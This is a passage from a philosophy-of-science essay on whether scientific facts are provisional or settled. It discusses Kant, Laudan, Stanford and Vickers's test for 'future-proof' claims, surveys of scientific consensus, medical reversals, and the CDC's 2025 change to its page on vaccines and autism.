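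Reichenbach also explained how experience can overturn such principles. It cannot test any of them in isolation, but several together may conflict with what people observe. For example, the seemingly self-evident principle of absolute time conflicts with the behaviour of light when combined with the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all uniformly moving observers and the usual practice of generalising from measurements. Physicists resolved the conflict by giving up absolute time. Within a few years Reichenbach stopped calling such principles a priori, partly because the philosopher Moritz Schlick persuaded him that they were conventions.

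The philosopher Michael Friedman revived the idea in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). In Newton's physics, the law of gravitation is an empirical claim, which astronomers can test against the motions of planets. But the law is about accelerations, and "acceleration" has no definite meaning until the laws of motion settle what counts as moving uniformly. So the laws of motion and Euclidean geometry have a different role from the law of gravitation, because they make it possible to test that law. In Einstein's theory, the mathematics of curved spaces and the principle that gravity affects all freely falling bodies alike have this role.

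The obvious objection comes from W. V. Quine, who thought that the claims of science are tested against experience together and differ only in how reluctant people are to give them up. Physicists do test the principle about falling bodies. The French satellite MICROSCOPE compared how titanium and platinum fall and found no difference to within a few parts in a million billion. Friedman answers that Einstein took a well-tested finding and gave it a new role, as the rule that connects his geometry with the paths of real bodies. On this view, a principle is constitutive because of its role in a theory, whatever its origin. That is a good reply as far as it goes, but it means that "a priori" no longer implies "independent of experience", which was Kant's main point in using the term.

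Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who described scientific revolutions as changes of framework, told interviewers in 1995 that he explained his position by calling himself a Kantian with movable categories. He also kept a counterpart to Kant's thing in itself, saying in a 1990 lecture that something permanent must lie behind the changing frameworks but that nobody can describe it.

Kuhn's scientists abandon a framework when observations keep failing to fit it. They do not abandon it for leaving the permanent something behind those observations undescribed, since every framework does that. So even if each framework shapes what its users observe, this does not revive the argument from things in themselves, or show that every framework is temporary. Most revisions also do not involve a change of framework. Painter, Tjio and Levan agreed on what chromosomes are and how to count them, so nobody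 can defend Painter's count of 48 as correct by the standards of an earlier framework.

### Where the provisional notion applies

The scientific notion of fact suits what Kant called empirical judgements. These have only comparative universality, and new observations, which are themselves of appearances, can count against them. The only serious difficulty is with the word "know". On Kern's reading, a biologist who admits that her evidence for 46 chromosomes might mislead her is admitting that she does not know the number. On Chignell's, she may know it, though she cannot regard it quite as Gould recommends. She may listen to opposing evidence, but if she knows the number, she does not expect that evidence to prevail.

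Science's provisional notion of fact fits Kant's a priori principles poorly, even though philosophers and physicists have found that some of them are revisable. Scientists accepted the chromosome count by confirming it until further tests seemed pointless, but they relied on Euclidean geometry and the causal principle in order to make tests. Giving up such a principle means finding another that can serve the same purpose, so physicists could hardly have abandoned Euclid because of an anomalous measurement before mathematicians had worked out other geometries. These principles are provisional, but calling them well confirmed leaves out most of the reason for holding them.

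Science's provisional notion of fact does not apply to claims about what things are like in themselves. Accepting a claim provisionally requires evidence for it and further evidence that could lead to its withdrawal, and on Kant's account people have neither for these claims. The question of what a chromosome is apart from every human way of perceiving it is therefore not an unsolved problem in biology, and biologists have no answer to it that they could call provisional. Kant's limit would be the same whether all established facts were later overturned or none were.

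## Are some scientific facts settled for good?

Kant's limit gives no reason to expect scientists to withdraw any particular fact, but the history of science might. Scientists have often been sure of things that turned out to be wrong, so the same may happen to today's established facts. In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Vickers (2022) notes that people who spread doubt about science often use this argument. He thinks it fails, and that many scientific claims will last as long as science does.

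### Successful theories that scientists gave up

The best-known list of abandoned theories comes from the American philosopher Larry Laudan, who compiled it to attack a form of scientific realism, the view that the theories of mature sciences are at least approximately true. Realists argue that the success of science would be a miracle if these theories were not approximately true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied that many theories succeeded even though the things they described do not exist. He counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, for example by explaining many things and leading to predictions that came true.

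Laudan's list has twelve entries. It includes the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a special substance. It also includes the crystalline spheres on which ancient and medieval astronomers placed the planets, and the ether that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space and carried light. He said the list could go on "ad nauseam", and guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms name real things, there were half a dozen successful ones whose central terms do not.

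Laudan guessed the six-to-one ratio without counting. His argument does not depend on it, because a few clear cases are enough to show that success does not guarantee truth. But without a count, his list cannot show that most of today's successful theories are false.

Most of the entries on Laudan's list are also explanations of things people already knew. Chemists who gave up phlogiston still believed that a candle goes out in a closed jar, and physicists who gave up caloric still believed that heat flows from hotter bodies to colder ones. So the list is better evidence that deep explanations are provisional than that everything in science is. But scientists have also been wrong about more than deep explanations. Laudan adds that geology was a successful science between about 1920 and 1960, when most geologists wrongly denied that continents move sideways. Their mistake was about the continents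 themselves, not about a hidden fluid.

### Alternatives nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that good evidence might keep leading scientists to false theories because they often choose a theory by eliminating its rivals. This method leads to the truth only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. Stanford argues that at each stage the available evidence also supported the later theories, which nobody had yet thought of. He concludes that today's best theories probably also have well-supported alternatives that nobody has thought of. He calls this argument the "New Induction" over the history of science in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

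Stanford concedes that today's theories are much better supported than any rival that scientists have produced, and that history offers only fallible evidence for his conclusion. Philip Kitcher answers such worries by saying that people should produce a rival explanation before asking anyone to doubt the one they have. This is sensible advice about what to work on, but a physicist in 1850 could have defended Newton's theory of gravity in the same way, and that theory turned out to be wrong.

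In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that the likelihood that scientists have missed a rival to a theory depends on how the scientific community is organised and how long ago the theory was proposed. Failure to find a rival is evidence that none exists if thousands of people have had good reasons to look for a century, but it is weak evidence if a small group with the same training has looked for five years. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) disputes Stanford's historical evidence and argues that scientists may eventually have evidence that no plausible alternatives remain.

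Stanford's argument also applies much better to some questions than to others. Nobody could have listed every possible theory of gravity in advance, but the number of chromosomes in a cell is a whole number, so the possible answers are easy to list. Biologists who believed the number was 48 had thought of 46, since Painter had counted 46 in his clearest cells. They were wrong because of their preparations and expectations. The argument from unconceived alternatives therefore gives little reason to doubt today's count, though other arguments might.

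### Claims that should last forever

Vickers calls a claim "future-proof" if it will last as long as science continues. His examples in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) include the claims that humans evolved from fish, that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy and that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. He thinks most people should identify such claims by looking at what scientists think of the evidence, because there is too much evidence for them to study themselves.

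Vickers's test for settled facts has two parts. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim without hedging and, if asked, to call it an established scientific fact. Their community must also be large, international and diverse in its perspectives. He says nobody has ever overturned a claim that met this test.

In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies to David Harker, a reviewer of his book, who asks how much a claim could change before it no longer counted as the same fact. Vickers answers that scientists can word claims so that they survive changes in the details. Biologists may revise their account of how smoking causes cancer, but it will still be true that smoking causes cancer. He adds that even Stanford believes this. If so, Stanford and Vickers disagree more about which parts of science to emphasise than about what scientists know.

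A false claim could last forever if nobody ever found the evidence against it. Asking whether a claim will last forever therefore tests only whether anyone will revise it, and a claim that passes could still be false or revisable.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Vickers's first chapter lists thirty individual facts. If one such fact in ten eventually failed, and the failures were independent, the chance that all thirty would survive is about 4% (0.9^30). Thirty survivors would therefore suggest only that fewer than one in ten fail. A thousand would suggest that fewer than about three in a thousand do. Vickers could probably find thousands, but many would be recent, and a recent fact may be an error nobody has caught yet. The wrong chromosome count lasted for 33 years.

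The reviewers worry most about diversity. Nicola Mößner asks when exactly a community is diverse enough. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín suspects that the argument is circular, because we identify reliable communities by their lasting claims and then use those communities to identify lasting claims. Vickers replies to Mößner that his criteria are sufficient but not necessary. He can make them very strict because he does not claim that every lasting fact would meet them. He replies to de Melo-Martín that we have other ways of knowing that some claims are beyond reasonable doubt, such as using GPS satellites to watch the continents drift.

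The satellite example is good, but it relies on evidence about continents, not on a poll of geologists. This suggests that the evidence itself is usually the strongest reason to think a claim will last, and that a consensus is useful to people who cannot judge that evidence.

Nineteenth-century physics shows how much Vickers's test depends on its diversity requirement. Physicists then agreed on many claims that their successors rejected, which looks like a counterexample to the test. Vickers replies that their community failed the test because it consisted of a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He suggests that more women would have made it more cautious, and cites studies, including one of investors, that found men more overconfident. These studies are weak evidence about what physicists would have done.

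The chromosome count raises a similar problem. Vickers could plausibly say that the biologists who studied human chromosomes before 1956 were too few and too alike. But people from many more backgrounds would probably have made the same mistake if they had all sliced preserved tissue and expected to see 48. The biologists needed a wider range of methods. Scientists' nationality and gender are at best a rough guide to whether they would notice one another's errors.

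De Melo-Martín and Harker also ask why anyone needs a category of permanent facts, when scientists could say they are very confident. Vickers points to the scientists who write the climate panel's reports, who must decide when a finding is certain enough to state without a qualifier. He says they rely on a shared intuition, and that one of them has asked where the boundary is between "established fact" and "very high confidence".

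### Asking 20,085 scientists

Vickers's test requires a way to measure agreement. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tried one out in June 2023, in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. They emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked how far they agreed that science had shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Nearly every email came from a colleague at the same institution, and answering took about ten seconds. They received 6,807 answers, a response rate of 33.9%.

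Overall, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed, which is less than the 95% in Vickers's test, even though hardly any scientist seriously disputes the claim. The mixture of fields does not seem to be the reason, since 93.5% of physicists agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some of those who did not agree followed Popper in thinking that nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, or disliked a simple statement about a disease that also depends on a patient's health. Some may have been careless or enjoyed being contrary. The survey's designers therefore treat about 93% as a baseline for a solid consensus when they ask this way.

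The real figure may be lower. Agreement was 95.2% among the first 4,505 people to answer but 93.2% overall, so only about 89% of the remaining 2,302 agreed. If people who needed a reminder agreed less often, the two-thirds who never answered might have agreed even less often.

Only 78% of scientists at Argentina's national research council agreed, which was unusually low. Six months later, the team asked scientists there whether scientific evidence shows that COVID-19 is caused by a virus, leaving out the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". This time 142 of 143 agreed. One explanation that Vickers and colleagues offer is epistemic contextualism. The colleague who sent the first email had introduced herself as a philosopher, so scientists may have thought she was asking about certainty in a philosopher's sense. Another explanation is that the phrase is awkward in Spanish. The two surveys cannot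 separate these explanations because the team changed the wording, but they show that a 95% threshold means little unless the question stays the same.

By January 2025 the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, but Linköping University (2025), a member, reported that the network's organisers were still looking for permanent funding.

### How often accepted treatments fail

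*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counted "medical reversals", in which a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one. It covered the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017.

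The reviewers found 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials of a medical practice, of which 1,373 tested new practices and 1,644 tested established ones. They identified 415 possible reversals and dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted. The remaining 396 are 13% of all the trials and 24% of the trials of established practices.

One reversal concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore them developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who did not. The stockings also caused harm, with adverse events in 5% of patients who wore them and 1% of those who did not.

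The figure is lower in cancer research. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 1,542 randomised trials published in leading cancer journals between 2009 and 2018, or 4%. Of the 1,542 trials, 495 tested established practices, so the comparable rate is about 13%.

We can't infer from these trials that about a quarter of established treatments, let alone established facts, are wrong, because researchers mostly test accepted practices that somebody doubts. Suppose doctors use a thousand practices, researchers test the hundred most doubtful, and 24 of those fail. The failure rate in the trials is 24%, but the trials have shown failure in only 2.4% of all the practices. Some of the other 900 may be useless too, but nobody can work out how many from the 100 tested. A trial can also miss a real benefit, so some reversals may themselves be mistakes.

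Doctors also often adopt a practice before there is good evidence for it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that few trials had tested compression stockings in people who had just had a stroke. Such practices were established in that doctors used them, but the evidence for many would never have satisfied Gould or the National Academy of Sciences. For a patient, the 24% is worth remembering when a doctor says only that a treatment is standard.

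Most astronomers once denied, with some reason, that the Earth orbits the Sun. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BCE that the Earth moves, but if it does, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody could then see such a shift. Friedrich Bessel measured one in 1838. Engineers now send spacecraft to other planets using calculations that would fail if the Earth stood still. The modern evidence favors the Earth's motion, whereas the ancient evidence fitted both views about equally well. When Einstein's theory replaced Newton's account of why planets move as they do, astronomers still held that the Earth orbits the Sun.

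### "Have not ruled out"

If every scientific fact is open to revision, people who dislike a fact can use scientists' willingness to revise it as an argument against it. A recent example comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency. Its website used to say that studies had shown "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *CDC Website Changes Statement to Not Rule Out Link Between Infant Vaccines* (2025). On 19 November 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, the agency replaced the page.

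According to CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not "evidence-based", because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The agency said the Data Quality Act, which sets standards for the information federal agencies publish, required the change to the page. It kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" but added an asterisk and a note saying it had agreed with the chair of the Senate health committee to leave the heading in place.

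Medical organisations objected at once. Paediatricians cited more than 40 studies of over 5.6 million people, according to NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025). The American Academy of Family Physicians published a joint statement, *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), in which medical and autism groups called the link between vaccines and autism an outdated and disproven idea.

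A fallibilist can object to the agency's reasoning that no study, however large, can rule out every possible effect. Danish researchers who followed 537,303 children reported in 2002 that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) were 0.92 times as likely to develop autism as those who had not. The statistical margin ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the study could not exclude an increase of up to 24%. A larger Danish study in 2019 followed 657,461 children and found a ratio of 0.93, with a margin from 0.85 to 1.02, so it could not exclude an increase of about 2%. A still larger study could narrow the margin further but not eliminate it.

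If a claim were evidence-based only when studies had ruled out every alternative, no claim that something is harmless could be evidence-based, not even the claim that bread does not cause autism. An infallibilist who holds that nobody *knows* vaccines are harmless must say the same about bread, but can still think there is excellent evidence that both are harmless.

The agency did not apply its strict standard to the opposite claim. It said that the rise in both autism diagnoses and the number of infant vaccines since the 1980s was a correlation that merits further study. It also picked out one result from the supplementary tables of a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, although the study found no overall increase in neurodevelopmental disorders. Tables of that kind can contain many comparisons. If researchers make fifty independent comparisons at the usual 5% level and there are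 no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92%. This is a reason to wait for another study to confirm the result, though it does not show that the result was a false alarm.

The agency had a point about how far the evidence extends. It quoted a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It also acknowledged that reviews had found strong evidence against a link between autism and MMR. So "MMR does not cause autism" has better direct support than "no vaccine causes autism". The agency could have carefully explained this vaccine by vaccine, along with what the studies of vaccine ingredients add. Instead it withdrew its support for the whole claim, including the part with the strongest evidence.

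### When a doubt raises the standard

Contextualism might seem to support the agency. Under Lewis's Rule of Attention, the mere mention of a link on an official page could make it false for readers to say they know there is none. On Blome-Tillmann's version, this would be so only for readers who stopped taking the absence of a link for granted, but many parents would stop doing so after reading a warning from a government health agency.

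Even then, contextualism does not imply that the agency was right. A higher standard can still be met, and the evidence about MMR meets a high standard. The rise in the standard would not weaken the evidence or mean that doctors spoke falsely when they told other parents that they knew.

High stakes do not automatically favour the doubter either. Parents would lose a lot by wrongly believing that a vaccine is safe, but also by wrongly refusing it, since their child could catch measles or whooping cough. Under the formula drawn from Rudner's argument, raising both harms in proportion does not change the threshold for acting.

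Contextualists describe when the standard for knowing rises, but they say less about when people *ought* to let it rise. In the cases where a doubt clearly deserved an answer, there was some reason to think the existing evidence would not have revealed the error. DeRose's wife pointed out that banks change their hours, and a visit two weeks earlier could not show whether this one had. Physicists suspected a fault in the neutrino timing because no other experiment had checked it. In both cases people could find out, by going into the bank or using another detector.

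The possibility that MMR causes autism once deserved this treatment. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues described twelve children with developmental problems. In most cases, parents or doctors blamed the vaccine. The *Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, but in 1998 there were few large studies, and researchers were right to do more. They have now been doing them for more than 25 years. Someone who raises the possibility again needs a reason why those studies would have missed the effect. The agency's suggestion that some children may be unusually vulnerable is a start, but it would deserve more weight if the agency had said which children and how a study could identify them. Without those details, anyone can repeat the suggestion after every negative study.

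So the provisional notion of fact helps people who deny established facts less than it seems to. Gould's "provisional assent" commits a scientist to withdrawing a claim if good enough evidence appears, and Peirce thought that doubt needs a reason just as belief does. The agency offered only the possibility of error. But slogans such as the Academy's 1999 remark that truth in science is "never final" leave out the condition about evidence, and a reader who sees only the slogan could easily think that any claim is open to dispute.

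It is hard to say how much harm this does. In a February 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, after the page had changed, 69% of US adults said they had at least moderate trust in vaccine scientists. In May, 48% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), although almost all climate scientists say it is. Neither figure shows whether talk of provisional facts has made people more doubtful.

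### "Beyond scientific dispute"

Two months before the CDC changed its page, the US National Academies treated the remaining uncertainty about harm from greenhouse gases very differently. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, and an Academies committee reviewed the evidence. In September 2025, the committee reported that the evidence of current and future harm from human-caused greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute".

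Taken literally, this was false, since five researchers had disputed much of it that summer in a report for the Department of Energy. The committee presumably meant that the evidence leaves no reasonable ground for dispute. A fallibilist can accept that, because it describes the evidence people have now and does not rule out later evidence against the claim. The committee could also leave open how great the harm will be, as the climate panel did with the amount of warming.

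Opponents can respond to the phrase by producing a dissenter, as if that were enough to refute it. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* does the calculation for a petition against evolution that more than a thousand people have signed. The petition's organisers count engineers, surgeons and mathematicians as scientists. By that definition there are at least ten million scientists, so a thousand signatures are compatible with 99.99% agreement. What dissenters have found matters more than how many there are. Tjio and Levan were only two people, but their chromosome counts led biologists to give up the number 48.
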